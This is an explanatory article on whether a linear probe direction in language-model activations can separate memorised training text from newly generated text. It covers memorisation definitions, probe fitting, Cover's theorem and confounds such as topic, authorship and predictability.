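# Whether a linear direction separates memorised training text from newly generated text in a language model

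## Memorised text, new text and directions in activation space

A large language model learns from a very large collection of documents to predict the next short piece of text, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Much of what it writes is new, in the sense that no training document contains the same run of words, but it sometimes copies a passage from its training data. Researchers have studied this copying for years, mainly because training data can include private details and copyrighted work. That research has led to the narrower question of whether the model's internal activity differs between copying and writing new text, and whether a single linear measurement can detect the difference.

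Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, gave Pythia-70M, a very small research model, the opening words of the MIT licence, a short legal text that programmers attach to software they give away. The model completed the preamble almost word for word. Its average log-probability was −0.624 per token (a word or part of a word), equivalent to roughly a 54 per cent chance for each correct token. If the same model started from another opening and produced licence-like sentences found in no training document, the vocabulary and tone would be much the same, and a reader who did not know the MIT licence by heart could not tell which output was copied. For comparison, Rupa and Andy wrote their own paraphrase of the licence, which begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". Such text, unmemorised but similar in style, length and vocabulary, is called a matched control.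 Their main set included a control only if the model gave its tokens less than about a 5 per cent chance each.

### Memorisation, recitation and membership

Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to continue a training passage word for word from its opening. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the first part of the passage and checking whether it produces the rest. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) defines it this way and distinguishes it from remembering a fact in other words or picking up a style. Recitation is the act of producing the memorised text. Pythia-70M, for example, has memorised the MIT licence but recites it only when a prompt triggers it.

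A model can also reproduce text it has not memorised. An instruction-following model will repeat almost anything on request. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked one to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and it repeated both groups equally often. Models can also guess short passages. Asked for the last ten tokens of a Wikipedia passage, OLMo 2 32B succeeded on text from outside its training data about a quarter as often as on text from inside it, so a fair share of the apparent memorisation was good guessing. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example "The murder was committed by", which a model may finish with "John Doe" simply because the name is a common placeholder. Their test checks whether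 an ending is much more likely after its own opening than after openings drawn at random from the training data. In large Llama and OPT models, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that the older test would have labelled memorised failed this stricter one.

Counterfactual memorisation goes at the problem through training. A model has memorised a text in this sense if it predicts the text well only when the text was in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the score of a text *x* as

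$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{average accuracy on } x \text{ with } x \text{ in training} - \text{average accuracy on } x \text{ without it}$$

where accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. To estimate it they trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and compared the models that had seen a document with those that had not. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65. Notices about new stock options, which differ from one another in little more than the company's name, scored about 0.036.

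By the same reasoning, the MIT licence should score close to zero even though the model recites it, because so many copies exist that removing one changes almost nothing. A high score also does not guarantee recitation, because the score is an average, and a model that gets nine tokens in ten right will still make an error within a sentence or two.

A text is a member if it was in the training data. A model can train on a text without memorising it, so a failed completion does not show that the text was absent. A model can also complete a text that was not in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model completed, deleted them from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. In many cases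 near-duplicates had stayed in the data, and other passages followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. After the filter also removed partial matches, a retrained model completed only about 1 per cent of the passages.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) compares an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. Both can recite it, but the German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so less of that recitation depends on memory. The paper also shows that definitions of memorisation can disagree badly. Ghosh, Das and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on an artificial language and followed three strings that appeared with different frequencies. Under a fixed threshold on prediction error, the most frequent string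 counted as memorised first, at epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the least frequent last, at epoch 12. The counterfactual measure put the three in the opposite order.

The definition affects the search for a direction because it determines which texts count as memorised. Recited texts tend to be licences, scripture and famous speeches, while counterfactually memorised texts are more often unusual one-off documents like the press release. The same feature of the model's internal state may not pick out both.

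### Activations, directions and probes

A model first cuts its input into tokens. "Giraffe", for instance, may become "gira" and "ffe", an example from Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*. Each token starts out as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of processing steps called layers. A layer draws on the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it, computes an update and adds the update to what is already there. An activation is the vector that the model has computed for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running sum that carries on from layer to layer. Writing $h_\ell$ for the activation after layer $\ell$ and $u_\ell$ for that layer's update,

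$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell$$

Pythia-70M has six layers, so each token has seven activations, counting the starting vector. Each activation in OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium holds 1,024 numbers. Both models turn a token's final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. A direction is a vector of length one in that space. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, which gives a single number. With two axes, for example, projecting the activation (3, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

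A linear probe is a classifier built on this operation. The researcher collects activations $h$ labelled, say, "memorised" or "not memorised", then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ tends to be positive for the first group and negative for the second. The resulting boundary is flat, and the weights, scaled to length one, give the direction. Two sets are linearly separable if some flat boundary divides them without error. This happens very easily with a thousand numbers per activation and only a handful of passages, so a good score needs careful checking.

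The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, which covers all features, from a weak form, which covers some. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong form as almost certainly false for language models, although many individual features are approximately linear.

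Truth is a well-studied example. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes later work showing that one boundary separates true and false statements even on unrelated subjects, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "The capital city of France is Rome", and that pushing activations across it nudges the model towards true or false completions. "True" here mostly means consistent with the bulk of the training data.

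The days of the week, by contrast, need two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them in calendar order around a circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (October 2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, later found that the circle functions as seven separate states in the model, and that the points between them carry little meaning.

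A search for a linear direction can also fail because the researcher tests for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99 per cent. A weak result for one definition of memorisation would therefore not rule out a linear direction for another.

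### Three questions that look like one

The question of whether there is a memorisation direction combines three questions: whether a probe can detect memorisation, whether the direction is the same for every passage, and whether the model uses that direction when it recites. The survey by Lee and colleagues reports a similar split in earlier work on pairs such as "king" and "queen", with separate claims that a probe can measure a concept, that all the pairs share one subspace, and that adding a vector changes the concept.

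A probe can easily separate memorised text from new text without detecting memorisation. The MIT licence begins with permission "granted" and its control with permission "denied", so a probe that has learned to spot those words will sort the two perfectly. Rupa and Andy report that a probe trained on one memorised text and one control was right every time, on every model they tried, but had learned nothing about memorisation.

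Adding more passages does not by itself show that memorised text shares a common direction. Suppose a model marks seven memorised passages with orthogonal unit vectors, $u_1$ to $u_7$, one for each passage, and that the controls have no component along any of them. A probe with weights $w = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_7$ then gives 1 for every memorised passage and 0 for every control, so the two groups are linearly separable even though the seven passages share no common direction. If an eighth memorised passage is marked by another orthogonal vector, $u_8$, then $w \cdot u_8 = 0$ and the probe classifies it as new. Only a held-out-passage test, which scores the probe on a passage not used to train it, can distinguish this case from one in which all eight passages share a single mark.

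Even a shared direction may have no effect on the words the model produces. The model could encode a passage's familiarity in one part of its activations and use another part to predict the next word. In the weekday research, for example, Gupta and colleagues found that mentioning an early or late hour shifts a weekday's activation slightly but systematically along the circle, so the activation carries information about the hour. Yet when they pushed activations along the circle, the hour the model predicted hardly changed. Pushing along a different direction, off the circle, changed the prediction by an hour or two.

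The corresponding experiment for memorisation is to project the direction out by subtracting each activation's component along it, $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, while the model runs. If the model stops reciting but otherwise writes as before, it was probably using that direction. If it still recites, the probe had found a trace of memorisation that the model doesn't need for recitation. Some mismatch between the probe's direction and the model's is to be expected in theory, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats the vector along which a model represents a feature and the vector used to probe for it as separate objects.

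### Who wrote the text

A probe could probably be trained to tell training documents from text sampled from the model, but this would settle very little about memorisation. The two sets differ both in whether the model has memorised the text and in whether a person or a model wrote it.

| | Written by a person | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Memorised** | The MIT licence in Pythia-70M (Rupa and Andy); the Gettysburg Address in Pythia 1B (Slonski) | Invented news stories and blog posts by GPT-4o, after other models had trained on them repeatedly (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) |
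| **Not memorised** | The paraphrased licence (Rupa and Andy); a less familiar speech (Slonski) | Documents by GPT-4o that the other models never trained on (Kirchenbauer and colleagues); a licence that a model makes up |

Comparing training documents with model samples means comparing the top-left cell of this table with the bottom-right, so the two sets differ in both authorship and memorisation. Any direction that encodes authorship will separate them just as well as one that encodes memorisation, and we cannot tell from the probe's score which one it found. The training documents will also include many that the model saw but did not memorise.

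A transformer, the design behind all these models, computes the same activations for the same tokens whether a user typed them or the model sampled them, so any signal of authorship has to come from the choice of words. Sampling favours tokens that the model rates as likely, whereas human authors often choose words that it rates as unlikely. Model-written text is therefore more predictable, meaning that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually follow. Recited text is also highly predictable. In this respect, a recited licence may look more like the model's own prose than like an ordinary page by a human writer, so confusing authorship with memorisation can hide a real difference between memorised and new text as well as create a false one.

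Comparing memorised and unmemorised texts by the same kind of author keeps differences in authorship from being mistaken for memorisation. Slonski paired each memorised text with a similar unmemorised one, such as a speech with a speech. He also explored controls written by a language model, which are easier to produce in bulk but differ in authorship when the memorised texts are by people. Using model-written text for both sides allows an even closer match. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write several documents about each of many fictional events, in five styles, and in one version of the dataset they held back one document per event and style. Llama and Gemma models trained on the rest learned to recite them, but almost never completed the ones held back. The dataset was built to study how models learn facts, but it also supplies memorised and unmemorised text by the same author,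 on the same events and in the same styles. If a direction tracks memorisation whoever wrote the text, a probe fitted on human-written licences and speeches should also pick out the invented news stories that a model has memorised.

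## How to search for the direction and what can imitate it

### Fitting a direction and testing it

Most searches for a memorisation direction follow the same five steps. Rupa and Andy's search on Pythia-70M is a convenient example because it is small.

1. Choose passages that the model has memorised. They started from nine well-known texts, including four software licences, two stock lines of Python code and the filler text "Lorem ipsum", and kept those whose tokens had an average log-probability above −2.0, or roughly a 14 per cent chance each.
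2. Write a matched control for each passage and check that the model has not memorised it. Seven pairs passed both checks.
3. Run every text through the model and record the activation at a fixed token and layer. They used the last token, and put each of 24 neutral openings in front of every text in turn, which gave 24 slightly different activations per text at each layer.
4. At each layer, fit a direction along which the memorised texts score high and the controls score low.
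5. Repeat the fit with one pair left out, score the direction on that pair, and continue until every pair has had its turn. This is the held-out-passage test.

The first step is difficult because a passage can count as memorised on one measure and not on another. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, planted twenty coded strings in a model, trained it further on other data and checked whether the strings were still memorised. In one run the average prediction error over the first twenty tokens hardly changed, but the model got the string wrong in 12 per cent of attempts because the damage was on a later token. In another run the average rose, but about 99 per cent of the rise came from the fixed wording in front of the code. It is safer to measure prediction error and also have the model produce each passage.

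For the third step, Slonski chose to label individual tokens instead of whole passages. He took up to 100 from each text, which gave 10,000 examples from 100 memorised texts and their partners. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so they must all go in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a probe can score well by recognising the text.

The simplest way to fit a direction is to subtract one class mean from the other. If $\mu_M$ is the average activation of the memorised passages and $\mu_C$ that of the controls, then

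$$w = \frac{\mu_M - \mu_C}{\lVert \mu_M - \mu_C \rVert}, \qquad t = w \cdot \frac{\mu_M + \mu_C}{2}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so $w$ has length one. The threshold $t$ lies halfway between the two means, and a new activation $h$ counts as memorised if $w \cdot h > t$.

Logistic regression, which Rupa and Andy used, turns the projection into a probability:

$$p(\text{memorised} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

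It looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a memorised passage and 0 for a control. The sum grows when the probe is confidently wrong, and the last term keeps the weights small. The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas logistic regression also takes account of how the points spread around them. Nothing in the formula is specific to memorisation. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same one to predict whether a model's answer to a question is correct.

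As a small example, suppose that each activation has only two numbers, that three memorised passages give (5, 10), (8, 6) and (11, 2), and that their controls give (1, 7), (4, 3) and (7, −1). Neither number separates the groups by itself. The first ranges from 5 to 11 for the memorised passages and from 1 to 7 for the controls, and the second also overlaps. The class means are (8, 6) and (4, 3). Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.8, 0.6). Every memorised passage projects to 10 (for the first, 5 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6) and every control to 5. The threshold is 7.5, which classifies all six passages correctly.

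On four new passages the direction does a little worse:

| New passage | Activation | Projection | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | (6, 7) | 9.0 | Memorised |
| Memorised | (7, 2) | 6.8 | Not memorised |
| Control | (2, 4) | 4.0 | Not memorised |
| Control | (5, 3) | 5.8 | Not memorised |

Three out of four are classified correctly, an accuracy of 75 per cent. Logistic regression could arrive at the same boundary with $w$ = (0.8, 0.6) and $b$ = −7.5, which gives the original memorised passages a probability of 0.92 and their controls 0.08. Doubling $w$ and $b$ leaves the boundary unchanged but moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, which looks like a better fit. Whenever the two groups are separable, the weights can keep growing in this way without limit, so the formula needs the penalty on large weights.

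### Why a perfect split proves little

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of sorting a set of points into two classes a flat boundary can achieve. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the number of separable labellings is

$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

provided that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. The proof adds one point at a time. If some boundary for an existing labelling can pass exactly through the new point, nudging it to either side produces two labellings of the larger set. Every other labelling produces one. A boundary that has to pass through a given point has one degree of freedom fewer, so there are $C(N, d-1)$ labellings that double, and

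$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1)$$

Repeating this step down to a single point gives the formula.

A probe with an offset $b$ does not have to pass through the origin, which is equivalent to having one more dimension. The sum then runs up to $d$, and *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives this version as an upper limit for any set of points. For example, there are 16 ways to label the four corners of a square with two labels, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. A straight line cannot separate the other two labellings, in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and the two diagonal pairs have different labels.

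Seven memorised passages and seven controls in Pythia-70M give fourteen activations of 512 numbers each. With $N$ = 14, every term beyond $k$ = 13 is zero, and the remaining terms add up to $2^{13}$ = 8,192. Doubling this gives $2^{14}$ = 16,384, the number of possible labellings. A flat boundary could therefore separate the memorised texts from the controls, but it could also separate texts with even and odd numbers of letters, or two groups chosen by coin toss. The 24 neutral openings raise the number of activations to 336, which is still fewer than 512. A random labelling is as likely to be inseparable as separable only when $N$ reaches about $2d$, which is 1,024 points here. Real activations may not be in general position, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are then separable. For fourteen texts, though, the argument only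 requires the activations to be linearly independent.

So accuracy on the training passages is not evidence here, and we have to rely on the held-out score. Even for that score, chance is not always 50 per cent. A probe's sign is arbitrary, so Rupa and Andy sometimes report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. In their simulation with seven held-out passages, a useless probe averages 0.656 on that measure. Taking the best of five layers as well raises chance scores much further. When they shuffled the labels 200 times, the 95th percentile of the best score was 0.929.

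Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to measure how much a probe can learn by rote. They trained probes to label words with their part of speech, then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. A probe can only solve this control task by memorising each word's tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

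| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have learned almost anything. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear one learned the random tags for most words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In the model tested, the first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than the second, but the second was 5.4 points more selective.

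Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, points out that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. The same difficulty arises with memorisation, which is a property of a passage. A probe cannot predict random labels for passages it was not trained on, so its score on shuffled labels will be near chance whatever it has learned. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and every cue, so a probe that detects only legal language will beat the shuffled-label score as easily as one that detects memorisation.

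Shuffling labels within groups is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it answer a question directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than the control, by 0.28 on average in one model and 0.26 in another. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The equivalent control for memorisation would be to shuffle labels separately within each type of text, such as licences or speeches.

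No single control is enough, because each leaves some of the imitators in place.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Luck and overfitting | Every real difference between the two groups |
| Untrained model | Cues in the tokens themselves | Anything learned in training, including topic and confidence |
| Two sets of unmemorised paraphrases | Differences that arise between any two matched sets | Predictability, and anything that marks a text as a paraphrase |
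| Held-out sources | Cues peculiar to one kind of document | Cues that all the memorised sources share, such as age |
| Same kind of author on both sides | Human against machine style | Topic, date and predictability |
| Predictable but unmemorised text | The model's confidence | Traces of whatever made the text predictable |

### Topic, vocabulary and date

If the memorised texts are mostly licences, scripture and speeches and the controls are random web pages, any direction for "religious" or "legal" will separate the two groups, and such directions are common. *AdaptiveK* (2025) lists topic, sentiment, political ideology and time among the features that earlier studies found language models represent linearly.

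Matching each passage with a control of the same kind removes most of this, though some remains in the early layers. Slonski put the words "Here is a passage from the Bible" in front of speeches that Pythia 1B had not memorised. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score from his memorisation probe rose from 54 to 86 at the first layer and from 14 to 58 at layer 5, but only from 0 to 2 at the last. Rupa and Andy saw something similar with 19 legal passages that GPT-2 Medium had not memorised. A probe on the starting vectors classified 94 per cent of them as memorised, compared with 15 per cent for a probe at layer 21. A high score in the first few layers probably reflects register more than memory.

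Rupa and Andy's main control is a second set of paraphrases. They train one probe to tell memorised passages from the first set, and another to tell the first set from the second. Neither set is memorised, so the second probe shows how well two matched sets can be separated for reasons other than memorisation. They subtract its held-out accuracy from the first probe's and call the difference the memorisation-specific gap. The correction is large, with the second probe reaching an accuracy of about 0.7 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 on Mistral-7B in the middle layers. A study without this control might have attributed that accuracy to memorisation.

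However, the subtraction would not remove a difference that separates the originals from both sets of paraphrases but does not separate the sets from each other. Refusal would be such a difference if many of the paraphrases turn a permission into a refusal, as both paraphrases of the MIT licence do. The first denies the permission that the licence grants, and the second begins "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently". Any awkwardness that comes from rewriting a famous text would also remain.

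Holding out whole passages removes words that occur in only one of them, but licences share a good deal of vocabulary, which the classifier could still use. One check is to train the same classifier on word counts alone. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, testing probes that predict a later word from the current activation against a model based only on word frequency. The probes were no better at predicting eight tokens ahead. Another check is to match the words themselves. Rupa and Andy built 12 memorised and control continuations with the same opening and the same distribution of tokens, and held-out accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.73. That is above chance but well below the near-perfect scores on their main set, so vocabulary may account for a fair part of those scores.

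An untrained model gives a broader test of the same thing. Its weights are random and it has memorised nothing, so whatever a probe finds must come from the tokens and the architecture. Belinkov's review warns that probes can extract a surprising amount from such random features, and they did here. The memorisation-specific gap averaged 0.188 across the layers of an untrained Pythia-70M, nearly three fifths of the 0.323 average in the trained model. In the untrained model the gap was largest at the first layer and had disappeared by the last, so evidence of memorisation has to come from the deeper layers of a trained model.

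The difference in date between the two groups is harder to remove. Text that has been copied thousands of times is usually old, while researchers write their controls now. Holding out sources doesn't help if all the memorised sources are old. Researchers can avoid the problem by drawing both groups from the same period. Failure to do this has undermined several benchmarks for detecting whether a text was in the training data.

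### Human and machine authorship

Model-written controls introduce a difference between human and machine prose, which is easy to find in activations. *RepreGuard* (2025) describes a detector of machine-written text that works much like a memorisation probe. A language model reads pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a machine. The method subtracts one activation from the other in each pair and finds the main direction of these differences at each layer. It then scores a text by averaging its projections onto these directions over all tokens and layers. With 512 training pairs, it reached an average AUROC of about 95 per cent, including on text from language models not used in the training pairs. The human texts were scientific papers, BBC news, short stories and Yelp reviews. The model that read them had probably been trained on some of these, so someone who did not know how the pairs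 differed might mistake the method for a membership detector.

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) looked for a direction specific to a model's own writing. They showed Llama3-8b-Instruct, a chat model, news summaries and other short texts and asked whether it had written them. They computed a difference-of-means vector over the last ten tokens, using 290 pairs for which the model answered correctly about both texts. They then subtracted the vector's component along an unwanted direction, which they estimated from prompts that simply asked for answers such as "Yes" or "No". Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations could make it claim or deny having written almost any text. Removing the vector reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50 per cent to under 30 per cent.

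Length was an unexpected confound. In three of the four datasets, the model wrote longer texts than people did, and it used length as a clue. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to equal length, the model could still distinguish its own writing from people's, though mostly less accurately, but could hardly distinguish it from other chat models' writing.

The texts that scored highest on their vector were cheerful and conversational, and those that scored lowest were unpleasant or technical. Software licences are neither cheerful nor conversational, so if a study compared memorised licences with a chat model's ordinary output, this vector with its sign reversed would look very much like a memorisation direction.

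A probe can detect authorship even when the model cannot report it. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models did little better than chance when asked which of ten systems had written a text. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the base version of Llama3-8b, before chat training, also performed at chance when asked about authorship. But its activations along their vector were higher for the machine-written texts.

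Authorship also correlates with predictability, but not consistently. In Ackerman and Panickssery's data, the model's own text was more predictable to it than human text in all four datasets, in 99 per cent of pairs in one and 54 per cent in another. Its judgements about authorship, however, hardly depended on predictability. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on activations beat a baseline that used predictability alone. For one model, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, the human summaries tended to be more predictable when the original prompt was left out. Matching texts on either authorship or predictability will therefore not control for the other.

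### Predictability

Predictability is the most serious imitator because recited text is predictable almost by definition. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) measured this over 10,000 sentences and found lower entropy, meaning less uncertainty about the next token, when models produced memorised text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, also describes evidence that simple, low-entropy text is easier to memorise in the first place. A passage in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) is both memorised and predictable. It is a biblical list in which one tribe of Israel after another contributes 12,000 people, and a model could continue much of it from the pattern or from memory.

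Confidence can also be measured inside models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies individual neurons that adjust how sure a model's predictions are, and Slonski found a single number in Pythia 1B's residual stream that closely tracks certainty. Activations are usually recorded at a passage's last token, which makes it easier to mistake confidence for memorisation because the model predicts the next token from that activation.

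Suppose that the direction (0.8, 0.6) in the worked example encodes only the model's confidence. The results would be the same. The memorised passages would project to 10 because the model's confidence is high on them, and the controls would project to 5 because it is low. The probe would miss the memorised passage at (7, 2) because the model's confidence is lower there than on the other memorised passages. A researcher would see perfect separation and 75 per cent accuracy on new passages, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model has a memorisation direction.

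A researcher can expose the mistake by taking three texts that the model has never seen and putting each into the prompt twice. By the second copy, the model can predict nearly every word from the first. If the activations there are (6, 8), (8, 5) and (10, 5), they project to 9.6, 9.4 and 11.0, all above the threshold of 7.5, so the probe wrongly calls all three texts memorised. If the researcher refits the direction with these texts as the only controls, their mean is (8, 6), the same as that of the memorised passages, so the difference between the means is zero and gives no direction.

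The researcher needs to score the new texts separately. If they are added to the old controls instead, the combined control mean is (6, 4.5), the difference is (2, 1.5) and the fitted direction is again (0.8, 0.6). All three errors are then on the repeated texts, but a reader who saw only the accuracy of six out of nine might mistake it for a weak memorisation signal.

If there were a real memorisation signal, the repeated texts might instead average (11, 2). They would still project to 10 on the confidence direction, but their difference from the memorised mean would be (−3, 4). This gives a direction of (−0.6, 0.8), at right angles to confidence, which would be worth testing on new passages.

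The published controls mostly do not account for predictability. Rupa and Andy, for example, required an average log-probability above −2.0 for memorised passages and below −3.0 for controls, so a classifier using only that average would separate the two groups perfectly. Their second set of paraphrases is unpredictable too, so subtracting its score does not remove the effect of predictability. They note that boilerplate gets a high probability whether or not the model has stored it, and for a larger set of passages they therefore ranked documents by how many tokens the model reproduced. But the model still reproduced 98 per cent of tokens in the memorised group and 35 per cent in the controls, so a large difference in predictability remained.

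A simple first step is to compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the model's output probabilities. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) made this comparison for a probe that predicted whether an irrelevant cue in a physics question would shift a model's confidence. The probe did about as well as a baseline based on output entropy, although combining it with the other predictors gave a small improvement. If a memorisation probe cannot beat such a baseline on texts matched for predictability, there is little reason to say it detects memorisation.

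Predictable but unmemorised text is the stronger control, and repetition is a good way to make it. If a paraphrased licence appears twice in the prompt, the second copy becomes almost as predictable as the real licence while keeping the topic, vocabulary and author of the matched control. But repetition may leave its own trace. Slonski trained a separate probe to detect repetition and reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy, so a direction that separates memorised from repeated text could just be a repetition detector with the sign reversed.

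Using several kinds of predictable text can avoid this problem. When choosing which individual units to trust, Slonski labelled repeated passages, recalled facts and simple patterns all as "not memorised". More patterns would be easy to collect using the approach of Liu and colleagues, who had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, pick out completions simple enough to continue without memory. A researcher could then train the probe against repeated passages and test it against patterns and well-known facts. A probe that only detected repetition would fail this test.

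Work on lie detection suggests this kind of effort helps. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested existing truth probes on examples designed to separate truth from things that usually accompany it. Several did poorly on examples that separated truth from likelihood, and nearly all scored below chance on those that separated truth from compliance. A new probe, trained on data that broke these links, got a perfect score on all of these tests.

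## Probes trained on text the model recites

In December 2024, Slonski reported that probes could detect recitation with 99.9 per cent accuracy in Pythia 1B, a research model with about a billion parameters. In the first of two stages, he picked out a single unit inside the model. The accuracy figure comes from the second stage and depends heavily on that unit.

### A neuron that separates famous texts from obscure ones

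Slonski began with texts that a model was likely to have seen many times, including speeches, Bible passages, licences, nursery rhymes, anthems and common disclaimers. He tested each by hand and kept 100 for which Pythia predicted the correct words with very high confidence. He then labelled individual tokens in these texts and in their matched controls. He left out any parts of the famous texts that the model had not memorised, and used only the last token of each word, because a model completes a half-written word without relying on memorisation. This left 5,000 memorised and 5,000 unmemorised tokens.

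He then took each individual number that the model computes, compared its values on the two groups of tokens, and ranked the numbers by Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_M - \bar{a}_C}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{s_M^2 + s_C^2}{2}$$

Here $\bar{a}_M$ and $\bar{a}_C$ are the averages of one such number over the memorised and the unmemorised tokens, and $s_M$ and $s_C$ are the standard deviations. The two groups are the same size, so the pooled variance $s^2$ is the average of their variances. *d* is the gap between the two means in units of the pooled standard deviation $s$. Slonski counted a *d* of 1 or more as an effective separation, which is a low bar. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 69 per cent of tokens correctly when *d* is 1. Reaching 99 per cent requires a *d* of about 4.7.

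The best separators were mostly in the MLPs. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the part of a layer that expands an activation into a longer list of numbers, applies a fixed function to each, and condenses the result into an update for the residual stream. In Pythia 1B, it expands 2,048 numbers into 8,192, each called a neuron. The best neuron in layer 10 classified 99 per cent of the tokens correctly.

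A neuron like this is already a linear probe, except that the model learned the weights itself. Before the fixed function, the value of a neuron in layer 10 is

$$z = w \cdot \tilde{h}_9 + b$$

where $\tilde{h}_9$ is the activation after layer 9, centred and rescaled. A threshold on $z$ therefore amounts to a nearly flat boundary in the residual stream. If the neuron really separates recited text from new text, its weights $w$ point along a memorisation direction.

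Slonski apparently measured the 99 per cent on the same texts that he used to choose the neuron. For a probe with thousands of adjustable weights, that score would be very weak evidence. With a single neuron, the only choices are which neuron to use, where to put the threshold and which side of it counts as memorised. Pythia 1B has 131,072 MLP neurons across its 16 layers. If each of 200 texts had one value per neuron, a threshold on one neuron could label the texts in at most 400 ways, and all the neurons together could produce at most about 52 million of the $2^{200}$ (roughly $10^{60}$) possible labellings. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation for the score.

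The neuron must therefore respond to a real difference between the two groups, but that difference may not be memorisation. The obvious alternative is confidence, because he selected the memorised texts for high confidence.

### Two million tokens labelled by one neuron

Training probes takes far more labelled data than anyone could prepare by hand, so Slonski used neuron 1857 in the MLP of layer 10 to produce the labels. He took 200,000 random documents, about 400 million tokens, from SlimPajama, a large public collection of training text, and left out its computer code. A token counted as memorised if it belonged to a run of at least ten tokens that all fell on the memorised side of the neuron's threshold. Unmemorised tokens came from runs on the other side. He collected a million of each and trained linear and two-layer probes at every layer. Accuracy was already very high at layer 3 and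 approached 100 per cent in later layers.

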